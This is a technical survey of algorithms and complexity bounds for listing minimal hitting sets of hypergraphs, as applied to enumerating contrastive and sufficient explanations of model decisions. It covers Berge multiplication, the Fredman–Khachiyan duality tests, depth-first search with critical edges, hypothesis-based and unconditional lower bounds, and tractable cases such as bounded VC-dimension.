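After each round, the list holds exactly the minimal hitting sets of the edges processed so far. To see why, let T be a minimal hitting set of these edges. T contains a minimal hitting set T′ of the earlier edges, which was on the previous list, and some feature u of the new edge. T′ and u together hit every edge processed so far, so they must make up all of T, because T is minimal.

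| Edge added | Combinations | Minimal sets kept |
|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | {1}, {3} | {1}, {3} |
| {1,4} | {1}, {1,4}, {1,3}, {3,4} | {1}, {3,4} |
| {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3,4}, {3,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {3,4} |
| {2,4} | {1,2}, {1,2,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4}, {3,4} | {1,2}, {3,4} |

After the third edge, the list has three sets, one more than the final answer. The extra set {1,3} hits the first three edges but misses {2,4}. Adding feature 2 gives a set that contains {1,2}, and adding feature 4 gives one that contains {3,4}, so neither is minimal and both are dropped.

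On larger inputs, the computation can produce overwhelming numbers of sets like {1,3}. Eiter and colleagues give the example of a hypergraph whose edges are all the pairs of n points. With n = 40, this hypergraph arises from a model with forty yes/no features that outputs 1 when at most one feature is 0. For the instance with all features equal to 1, changing any two features flips the output, so there are 780 minimal contrastive sets. Each minimal sufficient set leaves out one feature, so there are forty such sets. If the program starts with the twenty disjoint pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, …, {39,40}, it holds over a million sets after processing them, as many as the model with twenty pairs of features has. The remaining 760 edges then reduce these to forty.

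A better order avoids this. If the program processes all the pairs containing feature 1, then the remaining pairs containing feature 2, and so on, the list never has more than forty sets. But some hypergraphs produce an oversized intermediate list under every order.

Berge multiplication is easy to program and works well when there are few edges. *Left-to-right multiplication for monotone Boolean dualization* (Boros, Elbassioni and Makino, 2010) proves that the method can finish in subexponential time on any hypergraph, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. In practice, the method needs a lot of memory, because the program must store a whole intermediate list to weed out the non-minimal sets. It also gives no confirmed explanations until it has processed the last edge. Before then, a set on the list may miss a later edge and therefore not be sufficient, so stopping halfway yields only candidates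 like {1,3}.

### From checking a list to completing it

Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms instead take the edges H and a list L of some of their minimal hitting sets, and check whether any are missing from L. If none are, H and L are *dual*, and a program that does this check is called a duality test.

When the list is incomplete, the test also returns a *witness*, a set X of features that hits every edge but contains no set in L. Such an X must contain a minimal hitting set that is missing from the list, and the deletion procedure finds one:

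1. Start with an empty list L.
2. Test whether H and L are dual. If they are, stop.
3. Otherwise run the deletion procedure on the witness X, testing each time whether the remaining features still hit every edge.
4. Add the result to L and go back to step 2.

In the running example, the list is empty at the first test, and the set of all four features is a witness. The deletion procedure can reduce it to {1,2}. The second test might return {2,3,4}, which hits all four edges without containing {1,2}. Removing feature 2 leaves {3,4}, which the program cannot reduce further. The third test confirms that the list is complete.

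Listing all k minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph therefore takes k + 1 duality tests, as Elbassioni (2026) notes in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*. The time bound for each test depends only on the edges and the sets found so far, not on how many remain.

A fast listing algorithm would also give a fast duality test. The test runs the algorithm for the maximum time it could need to produce an output of L's size, then compares the output with L. If the algorithm prints a different list or runs over time, the pair is not dual. Output-polynomial listing is therefore possible exactly when duality can be tested in polynomial time. Eiter, Gottlob and Makino (2002) cite this equivalence in *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals*.

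### A frequent feature in every dual pair

Fredman and Khachiyan's test picks a feature, splits the problem into a case with it and a case without it, and repeats this in each case. Poor choices of feature can make the number of cases grow exponentially. Their simpler version, Algorithm A, prevents this by picking a feature that occurs in many sets on one side of the dual pair. Every dual pair has such a feature.

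The proof starts from an inequality. Choose a random set X by flipping a fair coin for each feature. X misses a given edge E with probability 2^(−|E|), where |E| is the number of features in E, and it contains a given listed set T with probability 2^(−|T|). If H and L are dual, every X either misses an edge or contains a listed set, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1:

> Σ 2^(−|E|) over all E in H + Σ 2^(−|T|) over all T in L ≥ 1.

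In the running example, each of the four edges and two hitting sets contributes ¼, for a total of 1½.

Let m be the total number of sets in H and L. If every set had more than log₂ m features, each term would be below 1/m and the sum below 1, so some set has at most log₂ m features. If that set is in H, every set in L must share a feature with it, so one of its features occurs in at least a fraction 1/log₂ m of the sets in L. If it is in L, the same argument gives a feature that is frequent in H. With 1,024 sets in total, some feature occurs in at least a tenth of the sets on one side. Eiter and colleagues report that this bound is within a factor of two of the best possible, so a sharper version of the lemma would gain little.

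### Algorithm A

Before splitting, Algorithm A runs some quick checks that every dual pair passes:

- Every edge shares a feature with every listed set.
- The same features occur in H and in L.
- No set on one side has more features than the other side has sets.
- The sum above is at least 1.

*Algorithmic and Computational Complexity Issues of MONET* (Hagen, 2008) describes how each failure leads to a witness. In the running example with only {1,2} on the list, feature 3 occurs in the edge {1,3} but in no listed set. Removing the rest of that edge, feature 1, from the full set of features leaves {2,3,4}. This set hits every edge, because any edge it missed would lie inside {1}, and no edge does. It contains no listed set, because every listed set hits {1,3} without using feature 3 and so contains feature 1, which {2,3,4} lacks.

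If the sum is below 1, the program can build a witness by including or excluding one feature at a time, always choosing an option that does not raise the sum. After the last choice, each term is either 0 or 1. The sum is still below 1, so every term is 0, and the resulting set therefore intersects every edge and contains no listed set.

If all the checks pass, the program splits on a frequent feature x:

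- *With x.* The set X contains x, so it has already hit every edge containing x, and those edges disappear. The listed sets lose x.
- *Without x.* The edges lose x, and the listed sets containing x disappear.

H and L are dual exactly when both smaller pairs are dual. A witness from the case without x is also a witness for the original pair, and a witness from the case with x becomes one when the program adds x to it. Splitting the full running example on feature 1 gives the edges {2,3} and {2,4} with the list {2}, {3,4} in one case, and the edges {3} and {4} with the list {3,4} in the other. Both of these pairs are dual, so the original pair is too.

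The running time follows from the *volume* v of a pair, the number of edges times the number of listed sets. Suppose x occurs in at least a fraction ε of the listed sets. The case without x loses all of these, so its volume is at most (1 − ε)v. The case with x loses at least one edge, so its volume is at most v − 1. If x is frequent among the edges instead, the two cases change places. The number of calls T(v) therefore satisfies

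> T(v) ≤ 1 + T(v − 1) + T((1 − ε)v), with ε = 1/log₂ m.

Applying the inequality repeatedly to the term T(v − 1) gives at most about v copies of the other term, so T(v) is roughly at most v · T((1 − ε)v). Each reduction of the volume by the factor 1 − ε therefore multiplies the number of calls by about v. About (ln v)/ε = ln v · log₂ m such reductions bring the volume down to 1, so the total number of calls is about v^(ln v · log₂ m). Since v and m are at most polynomial in the combined size N of H and L, Algorithm A runs in time N^(O(log² N)).

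### Algorithm B

Algorithm A solves its two cases separately, while Algorithm B uses the answer to one case to shrink the other. Suppose Algorithm B has confirmed that the pair without x is dual and is now looking for a witness that contains x. Let X be the rest of that witness. X contains no listed set, so by the confirmed case it misses some edge of H. The full witness hits every edge, so the missed edge must contain x.

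The program can therefore go through the edges E that contain x, one by one, and look only for sets X that avoid the rest of E. This leaves very little of the list. A listed set without x has to meet E somewhere else, so X cannot contain it and the program can drop it. Only the listed sets that contain x can remain. In the running example with x = 1 and E = {1,3}, avoiding feature 3 reduces the remaining edges to {2} and the remaining list to {2}. (The actual algorithm would settle so small a pair by direct calculation.)

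If x occurs in a small fraction δ of the listed sets, each of these subproblems has volume at most δv. There are as many of them as there are edges containing x, say h. The recurrence is then

> T(v) ≤ 1 + T((1 − δ)v) + h · T(δv).

If x is rare among the edges instead, the program exchanges the roles of H and L. If x is common on both sides, it makes the same split as Algorithm A, but now both cases shrink by a fixed fraction. The threshold between rare and common is 1/χ, where χ is the number that satisfies χ^χ = v. For common features the recurrence is

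> T(v) ≤ 1 + 2T((1 − 1/χ)v).

This threshold balances the two kinds of split. Splitting on a rare feature can create up to v subproblems, but each has at most 1/χ of the volume of the problem being split. Because χ^χ = v, at most log v / log χ = χ such splits can happen in a row. Splitting on a common feature only doubles the number of problems, and about χ · ln v such splits bring the volume down to 1, which gives 2^(χ ln v) problems. Either way, the number of calls is v^(O(χ)). Since χ grows like log v / log log v, Algorithm B runs in time N^(O(log N / log log N)).

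The exponent improves considerably, since at a volume of ten billion χ is exactly 10, while (log₂ v)² is about 1,100. These are worst-case bounds, and Elbassioni reports that implementations of both algorithms run much faster than the bounds suggest. Hagen found B competitive with A in experiments, although programmers had long assumed that B's extra machinery would help only in theory.

Algorithm B has the best proven time bound of any sequential method for general hypergraphs. However, it repeats work, because each new hitting set requires another test on a list one set longer. Eiter and colleagues describe a randomized version of Algorithm A that reduces this repeated work by first guessing at a missing set. The original algorithms can also need far more memory than the edges take up. Eiter and colleagues credit Hisao Tamaki with a variant that keeps a quasi-polynomial time bound but needs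 only slightly more space than the input.

### Depth-first search with critical edges

Murakami and Uno (2011), in *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs*, build one hitting set at a time and keep no record of the sets they have already found. This makes it hard to recognise a non-minimal set, because there are no smaller sets to compare it with.

They solve this by recording the *critical edges* of each feature in the current set S, which are the edges that S hits only through that feature. Removing a feature that has a critical edge would leave that edge unhit, so a hitting set is minimal exactly when each of its features has at least one critical edge.

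The record is also easy to update. A new feature u takes over the unhit edges that contain it, and these become its critical edges. Any edge containing u that was critical for an older feature stops being critical. The older features can only lose critical edges, so once one of them has none left, no extension of S can be a minimal hitting set, and the program can abandon S. The search works as follows:

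1. If S hits every edge, print it and go back a step.
2. Otherwise choose an edge that S misses, preferably one with few available features.
3. For each available feature in that edge, add it to S and update the record. If every feature in S still has a critical edge, continue from step 1. Afterwards, take the feature out again.

To avoid printing the same set twice, the program bars a feature it has already tried from the branches for the remaining features of that edge. The search through the running example goes like this:

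| Current set S | Critical edges | Edges still unhit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1: {1,3}, {1,4} | {2,3}, {2,4} | extend |
| {1,2} | 1: {1,3}, {1,4}; 2: {2,3}, {2,4} | none | print |
| {1,3} | 1: {1,4}; 3: {2,3} | {2,4} | extend |
| {1,3,4} | 1: none; 3: {2,3}; 4: {2,4} | none | abandon |
| {3} | 3: {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,4}, {2,4} | extend |
| {3,4} | 3: {1,3}, {2,3}; 4: {1,4}, {2,4} | none | print |

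The set {1,3,4} hits every edge, but feature 1 is no longer needed, and the program detects this without comparing the set to {3,4}. Since an edge can be critical for at most one feature, the record never has more entries than there are edges. The memory needed is therefore proportional to the size of the input, even if the program prints millions of sets. Each printed set is also final, so an analyst who stops the search early keeps only minimal sufficient sets, though the list may be incomplete.

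Murakami and Uno also give a version based on a technique called reverse search. It takes the edges in a fixed order and visits each set on Berge multiplication's intermediate lists once, without having to store the sets. This saves memory but not necessarily time. Without further pruning, it still visits more than a million sets in the forty-feature example with the unlucky edge order.

The wasted work comes from sets like {1,3}, in which every feature has a critical edge but which no minimal hitting set contains. Hagen uses the same four edges to explain why a published time bound fails for an older search that builds sets in order of size. The bound would make sense if the search visited only subsets of the final answers, but all four mixed pairs, such as {1,3}, also pass the search's tests, and no final answer contains them. In larger hypergraphs built on the same pattern, such sets become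 too numerous for the bound to hold.

These dead ends can be detected in advance, but doing so can take a lot of computation. A set S is part of a minimal hitting set only if each of its features can keep one critical edge to the end, and the final set must then avoid all the other features of those edges. For {1,3}, the only choice is {1,4} for feature 1 and {2,3} for feature 3. This rules out features 4 and 2, so nothing can hit {2,4}. With more features in S and several critical edges for each, the number of combinations to try multiplies. Eiter and colleagues report that deciding whether a given set is part of some minimal hitting set is NP-complete in general.

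Which method is faster depends on how many contrastive sets and how many sufficient sets there are. Murakami and Uno expect that programs that store the sets they find will do better when there are few minimal hitting sets, and that depth-first search will do better when there are few edges. Depth-first search therefore suits an instance with few contrastive sets and very many sufficient sets, like the model with twenty pairs of features. Hörmann (2026), in *A Lower Bound for Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search*, calls Murakami and Uno's depth-first algorithm the fastest in practice on most instances.

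The algorithm has no matching worst-case guarantee. Hörmann constructs graphs that have only polynomially many minimal hitting sets, but on which the algorithm can take exponential time if it tries the features of an edge in a bad order. The original description doesn't specify this order. Hörmann proposes an ordering rule that makes the search output-polynomial on these graphs, but whether it does so on every hypergraph is an open question.

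## How slow the listing must be in the worst case

Fredman and Khachiyan's Algorithm B lists minimal hitting sets in time N^(O(log N / log log N)), where N is the combined size of the edges and the hitting sets. Nobody has proved a better general bound since 1996. In October 2026, *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) gave the first proof that output-polynomial time is impossible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH turned out to be false two weeks later, but the paper's construction is still sound, and together with an older and weaker hypothesis it leads to almost the same conclusion.

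Any such limit also applies to listing explanations. Any hypergraph can be turned into a model that has one yes/no feature per point and outputs 1 when every edge contains at least one feature equal to 1. For the instance in which every feature is 1, the minimal contrastive sets are the edges (leaving out any edge that contains another), and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Sufficiency is easy to test for this model, so if the hypergraph is hard, the difficulty of listing the explanations comes entirely from the search.

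### Why an NP-hardness proof is unlikely

Researchers usually give evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm by proving that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. One problem in NP is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains at most three variables, as in "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇".

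The natural candidate for such a proof is the duality test, which checks whether a list L contains all the minimal hitting sets of a hypergraph H. The question "is anything missing from L?" is in NP, because a missing set proves that the answer is yes. If it were also NP-hard, a polynomial-time program could turn any 3SAT formula into a pair H, L with a missing set exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Algorithm B could then decide in quasi-polynomial time whether the formula is satisfiable, and the same would hold for every other problem in NP. A proof of NP-hardness would therefore give a far faster algorithm for 3SAT than any now known.

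Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by allowing the reduction to take more than polynomial time. The reduction may turn the formula into a very large hypergraph, as long as the hypergraph's size stays well below 2ⁿ, the number of assignments to the formula's n variables.

### Turning a formula into a hypergraph

The first stage builds a hypergraph in which every satisfying assignment appears as a minimal hitting set:

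1. Cut the n variables into r blocks of at most b variables each.
2. For each block, create one point for every way of setting its variables, which gives up to 2ᵇ points.
3. Make each block an edge that contains all of its points.
4. For each clause, add an edge that contains every point whose settings already make the clause true.

Choosing one point from each block is the same as choosing an assignment. The chosen points hit every block edge, and they hit every clause edge exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. In that case they form a minimal hitting set, because removing any point would leave its block's edge unhit.

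For example, if the variables are p and q, each in its own block, and the clauses are "p or q" and "not p or not q", then the edges are {p=0, p=1}, {q=0, q=1}, {p=1, q=1} and {p=0, q=0}. This is the running example with the points renamed. Its minimal hitting sets are the two satisfying assignments, {p=0, q=1} and {p=1, q=0}.

If we add the clauses "p or not q" and "not p or q", no assignment satisfies all four clauses, and the edges are now all six pairs of points. There are still four minimal hitting sets, the sets of three points, and each contains both values of some variable. These sets correspond to no assignment, but a duality test would report that something is missing if they were not in L. There can be far too many to list, since a formula made of n/2 separate copies of this one has 4^(n/2) = 2ⁿ such sets.

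### Padding the edges

The second stage enlarges the edges so that every unwanted set is small. For a number t below r/2, it ensures that every hitting set with two points from the same block contains a hitting set of at most 2t points. Let M be the number of edges so far, and let q be a prime no smaller than M. All arithmetic is modulo q.

1. Give each point a polynomial of degree less than t, using different polynomials for different points of the same block. There are qᵗ such polynomials, so this works if no block has more than qᵗ points.
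2. Give each edge its own number modulo q. The *label* of a point at that edge is the value of the point's polynomial at that number.
3. Replace each edge by q^r larger copies, one for every list of numbers a₁, …, a_r modulo q. Each copy contains the original edge and also, from each block i, every point whose label at that edge differs from aᵢ.

Two different polynomials of degree less than t have the same value in at most t − 1 places. Modulo 7, for instance, 3x + 1 and x + 5 agree only at x = 2. Two points of the same block therefore have the same label at no more than t − 1 of the original edges.

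Padding doesn't help a set X that has at most one point in each block. Suppose X misses one of the original edges. One copy of that edge has each aᵢ equal to the label of X's point in block i. This copy leaves out all of X's points, so X misses it too. X therefore hits all the copies exactly when it hits all the original edges.

A pair of points u and v from the same block i hits every copy of all but at most t − 1 original edges. At an edge where their labels differ, aᵢ can equal at most one of the two labels, so every copy of that edge contains u or v. For each remaining edge, at most two more points of the hitting set hit all its copies, because the set contains either a point of the original edge or two points of some block whose labels differ at that edge. That makes at most 2 + 2(t − 1) = 2t points in total.

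So a minimal hitting set with more than 2t points has exactly one point in each block and represents a satisfying assignment. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives a minimal hitting set with r points, and r is more than 2t. The program tries all sets of up to 2t points and collects the minimal hitting sets among them in a list L. L is complete exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Kobayashi and colleagues disclose that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra originally found this proof. They then reconstructed, revised and verified it.

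### How large the hypergraph gets

The choice of t balances the sizes of H and L. With about t log n variables per block, there are about n/(t log n) blocks. Since q is polynomial in n, the number of copies of each edge is roughly 2^(n/t), ignoring constants in the exponent. L has to cover sets of up to 2t points, each taken from blocks of about 2^(t log n) points, so its size is roughly 2^(2t² log n). Increasing t therefore shrinks H and enlarges L. The two are about equal when t³ is about n/log n, and both sizes are then

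> 2^(O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3))).

For a million variables, again ignoring constants, the exponent is about 27,000 instead of a million. Raising the size to a fixed power only multiplies the exponent by a constant, so a polynomial-time duality test would solve 3SAT far faster than trying every assignment.

The saving appears only at large sizes. For a formula with 32 variables and 100 clauses, the construction uses t = 1, six blocks and q = 107. It produces up to 160 trillion edges, although the formula has only about four billion assignments. The reduction shows how the difficulty grows in the worst case, but an analyst is unlikely to encounter the hypergraphs it produces.

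ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0 no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(cn). To apply it, Kobayashi and colleagues express n in terms of N, the combined size of H and L. Up to constants, n is at least (log N)^(3/2) / (log log N)^(1/2). Under ETH, no duality test can therefore run in time

> N^(o(√(log N / log log N))),

where o(…) stands for anything that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets. A fast listing algorithm would give a fast duality test, so the same bound holds for listing. It excludes output-polynomial time, in which the exponent would be constant.

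### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3SAT in subexponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on 27 October, with a proof that a computer has checked. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

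> 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Because √(log n) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log log n, the exponent falls below cn for every constant c > 0, which refutes ETH. As a fraction of n, the exponent falls very slowly, and ignoring constants, it is about 97 percent when n is a million and still 66 percent when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

The refutation has no practical effect on solving 3SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The refutation also doesn't speed up listing hitting sets, because the reduction uses a duality test to solve 3SAT, not 3SAT to test duality. The statement "if ETH holds, listing is slow" is still a theorem, but the refutation removes the reason for believing the lower bound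 because it shows that ETH is false.

The refutation of ETH also undermines a follow-up, *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs* (Mary, 2026), which adapted the construction to hypergraphs whose edges have a bounded number of points. One result was that polynomial delay is impossible even when no edge has more than four points, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is stronger than ETH, so it is refuted too. Mary's proof keeps t fixed, so a fast listing algorithm would only reduce the exponent for satisfiability from n to a constant fraction of n. The new algorithms already do better than that, so whether such hypergraphs allow polynomial delay is open again.

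### What an older hypothesis preserves

In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Under SH, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any size, is satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because their exponent, though smaller than n, is greater than n^c for any fixed c < 1 once n is large enough.

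With the reduction of Kobayashi and colleagues, a polynomial-time duality test would solve 3SAT in time 2^(O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3))). For large n this is less than 2^(n^0.7), which contradicts SH. So if SH holds, no such test exists and, by the equivalence above, no algorithm can list the minimal hitting sets of every hypergraph in output-polynomial time.

The same argument rules out some slower algorithms. Suppose a duality test runs in time N^((log N)^(1/2−ε)) for some ε between 0 and ½. This equals 2^((log N)^(3/2−ε)). In the reduction, log N is O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), so the test solves 3SAT in time 2 to the power

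> O(n^(1−2ε/3) (log n)^(1/2−ε/3)).

The logarithmic factor grows more slowly than any power of n, so for large n the whole exponent is below n^(1−ε/2), which contradicts SH. Building the hypergraph takes less time, so it doesn't affect the conclusion. Brunner and colleagues also prove a general transfer theorem that covers subexponential reductions like this one, and applying it with log N as the parameter gives the same bound.

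Compared with the original bound, the only loss is an arbitrarily small constant ε in the power of log N. Even that may be recoverable. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, discusses another proposed replacement for ETH, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. It concerns graphs whose vertices form a grid of k rows and k columns, and says that no algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(k log k)) whether such a graph has one vertex in each row such that all the chosen vertices are joined to one another. According to Molter, the new 3SAT algorithms are not known to beat this bound. The padding construction can start from this problem too:

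- Group the rows into blocks, and create one point for every way of choosing a vertex from each row of a block.
- For each pair of unjoined vertices in different rows, add an edge containing every point that avoids one of the two by choosing a different vertex in its row.

The sizes then balance as before, with k log k in place of n, and the hypothesis gives back the original bound in full.

Output-polynomial time could also be ruled out even if SH is false, because the argument only needs 3SAT to take more than 2^(O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3))) time. A 3SAT algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.9) would refute SH but would not by itself affect this conclusion. The argument would fail if an algorithm solved 3SAT in time 2^(n^0.6).

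Kobayashi and colleagues consider the main open question to be whether a weaker assumption such as P ≠ NP is enough to rule out an output-polynomial listing algorithm that works for every hypergraph. Their reduction can't show this, because a polynomial-time duality test would only yield a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT, which P ≠ NP allows. Proving duality testing NP-hard, the usual approach, would put all of NP in quasi-polynomial time, which P ≠ NP doesn't exclude but SH does.

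### Lower bounds without any hypothesis

Without relying on any unproven assumption, Elbassioni proved lower bounds for Berge multiplication and the two algorithms of Fredman and Khachiyan.

When H and L are dual, there is no witness, so Algorithm A must carry out both halves of every split. Each split fixes one feature as in or out of a set X, so the calls form a decision tree that determines whether X hits every edge. If every such tree is large, Algorithm A is slow whichever features it splits on.

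Elbassioni uses a family of functions that begins with f₁ = "x₁ or x₂". Each later function combines four copies of the previous one on separate variables, as "(copy 1 and copy 2) or (copy 3 and copy 4)". The number of variables v grows in proportion to (log N)², where N is the size of the corresponding dual pair.

To bound the number of leaves from below, we can write each leaf labeled "yes" as a product, with a factor x for each variable its path sets to 1 and 1 − x for each variable it sets to 0. The sum of these products is the same polynomial for every decision tree that computes the function. Elbassioni replaces every variable in this polynomial with the complex number z = (1 + i√3)/2. Since z and 1 − z both have absolute value 1, so does each product, and the number of leaves must be at least the absolute value of the sum.

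For f₁, the sum is 2z − z², which has absolute value √3. If the sum for one function is u, the sum for the next is 2u² − u⁴, whose absolute value is roughly |u|⁴. So every decision tree has at least 3^((v+4)/12) leaves, and Algorithm A makes N^(Ω(log N)) calls, where Ω(…) means at least a constant times the expression in brackets. For large N this exceeds the upper bound for Algorithm B, so Algorithm A is provably slower than Algorithm B on this family.

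The bound is mild at modest sizes. The fifth function has 512 variables, and its dual pair has about a billion edges and two billion hitting sets, with a total size N of about 2³⁶. The proof gives at least 2⁶⁷ calls, which is less than N². This is consistent with Algorithm A's good performance in experiments.

For Algorithm B, Elbassioni adapts the padding construction so that it needs no formula. The points of each block are all the polynomials of degree less than t, and the original edges are the blocks and one empty edge. No point can hit the empty edge itself, so choosing one point per block never hits all of the empty edge's padded copies, just as if the formula were unsatisfiable. Every point then lies in most of the edges but in very few of the minimal hitting sets, which makes Algorithm B split the problem into a great many subproblems. A small share of these, but still a great many,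 are smaller versions of the same construction, with one block fewer and a degree limit one lower, and they split in the same way. Over t − 1 levels, the number of calls reaches N^(Ω(√(log N / log log N))).

Berge multiplication is also slow on the same hypergraphs, whatever order it processes the edges in. Whichever edge comes last, the hypergraph without it has a huge number of minimal hitting sets that miss that edge, and the program has to store them all before processing it. Ken Takata had earlier proved a weaker lower bound of N^(Ω(log log N)) for every order. Elbassioni found an order that matches this bound on Takata's hypergraphs, up to a constant in the exponent, so proving a stronger bound for every order required different hypergraphs.

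| Method | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | N^(O(log² N)) | N^(Ω(log N)) |
| Algorithm B | N^(O(log N / log log N)) | N^(Ω(√(log N / log log N))) |
| Berge multiplication | Subexponential | N^(Ω(√(log N / log log N))) |
| Any algorithm | N^(O(log N / log log N)) | Above N^((log N)^(1/2−ε)) for every ε > 0, if SH holds |

For Algorithm B, the exponent in the lower bound is the square root of the one in the upper bound. With N = 2¹⁰²⁴ and constants ignored, the exponents are about 10 and 102. The gap for algorithms in general is at least as wide, so even if SH holds, a quasi-polynomial algorithm much faster than Algorithm B may exist. Better analysis of Elbassioni's first family can't close the gap for Algorithm A, because the algorithm makes N^(Θ(log N)) calls on that family, so the lower bound for that family is already tight up to a constant in the exponent.

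The three unconditional bounds don't cover other algorithms, or even modest changes to these ones. Many of the subproblems that slow Algorithm B down are copies of one another, and the proof counts each copy separately, so it doesn't apply to a program that recognises copies and solves each distinct subproblem only once. The functions that slow Algorithm A down have formulas in which every variable occurs exactly once. Elbassioni notes that if the algorithm could also stop at functions of this type, it could accept these pairs at the first call. The bound for Berge multiplication comes from the size of the stored lists, so it doesn't apply to Murakami and Uno's depth-first search, which stores no such lists.

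## Models and structures for which the full list comes quickly

The lower bounds for listing minimal hitting sets come from hypergraphs that researchers built to be hard, with large edges that overlap heavily. The minimal contrastive sets of a real decision may have a much simpler structure. An analyst who has the contrastive sets can use a few measurements to tell in advance whether a fast algorithm applies. For some types of model, a fast algorithm is guaranteed to apply even without these measurements.

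### Four measurements

The hypergraph here has the features as its points and the minimal contrastive sets as its edges. Its *edge size* is the number of features in the largest edge, and its *degree* is the largest number of edges that contain the same feature.

*Treewidth* measures how close a hypergraph is to a tree. It is defined using a graph that has one node for each feature and one for each edge of the hypergraph, with each feature joined to the edges that contain it. Overlapping groups of nodes, arranged in a tree, cover this graph. Every joined pair must lie together in some group, and the groups that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. A graph without cycles has treewidth 1.

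The edges *shatter* a set U of features if every subset of U is the intersection of U with some edge. The *VC-dimension* is the size of the largest set that the edges shatter. In the running example, the edges shatter {1,3} because {2,4} contains neither 1 nor 3, {1,4} contains only 1, {2,3} contains only 3, and {1,3} contains both. No edge has three features, so the edges cannot shatter a larger set, and the VC-dimension is 2.

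| Minimal contrastive sets | Edge size | Degree | Treewidth | VC-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Twenty disjoint pairs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 780 pairs of forty features | 2 | 39 | 39 | 2 |
| A single set of forty features | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small value in any one column is enough for a guarantee. VC-dimension is the most general of the four measures, because it is small whenever one of the others is. Some edge must contain every feature of a shattered set, so if edges have at most r features, the shattered set does too. If the edges shatter k features, each of these features lies in at least 2^(k−1) edges, so a maximum degree of d limits k to 1 + log₂ d.

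### Small edges and small VC-dimension

If no edge has more than r features, a program can list the minimal hitting sets in incremental polynomial time for any fixed r. Mary credits this result to Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob (1995). To see why it holds, suppose that the program has found a list L of minimal hitting sets and wants to know whether any are missing. By duality, L is complete exactly when the minimal hitting sets of L are the edges and nothing else. The program can check this in two steps:

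1. For every group of r + 1 features, check whether some minimal hitting set of L contains the whole group. Such a set is too large to be an edge, so L is incomplete.
2. If there is none, every minimal hitting set of L has at most r features. Try all sets of that size and compare the results with the edges.

Step 1 is NP-complete when the group can be any size, but for r + 1 features there are at most |L|^(r+1) ways to give each feature its own critical set in L. If either step finds a minimal hitting set of L that is not an edge, the features outside it form a witness, which the deletion procedure can shrink to a missing set.

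When r is 2, the hypergraph is an ordinary graph, and classical algorithms run with polynomial delay. For larger r, the known algorithms slow down as the list grows, and the exponent of that slowdown increases with r. Mary proved that, if ETH holds, any single algorithm that handles every r must have some such increase. A better algorithm may exist if ETH is false.

Mary (2026), in *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension*, extends the guarantee to every class of hypergraphs with bounded VC-dimension. Choose a number k larger than the VC-dimension, and suppose that some minimal hitting set E of L is not an edge. There are two possibilities:

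- On some group of k features, E contains a combination that no edge contains. The program tries every group and every such combination.
- On every group of k features, E looks like some edge. By a result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma, only about nᵏ sets of n features can have this property, so the program builds them all and tests each one.

Checking a list L takes time O(2ᵏ(n|L|)^(k+1) + n^(2k+1)|L|), which is polynomial for fixed k but far from practical. With forty features, a VC-dimension of 2 and a thousand sets already found, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps for one check. The result shows that these hypergraphs are not hard in the way that general ones are, but a faster program such as Murakami and Uno's depth-first search may still be the better choice in practice.

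The theorem can also be used to recognise whole families of easy hypergraphs. If a family is closed under deleting features and edges, and does not include every hypergraph, then its VC-dimension is bounded. This is because a hypergraph that shatters k features contains a copy of every hypergraph on k points, so a family with unbounded VC-dimension would include every hypergraph.

### Low degree and low treewidth

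Minimal hitting sets can be listed with polynomial delay when the degree is low, as Kobayashi and colleagues note in their summary of the known easy cases. One method adds features one at a time, rather than edges. At step i, the program takes a minimal hitting set T of the edges that lie entirely within the first i − 1 features. It then considers the new edges, whose last feature is i.

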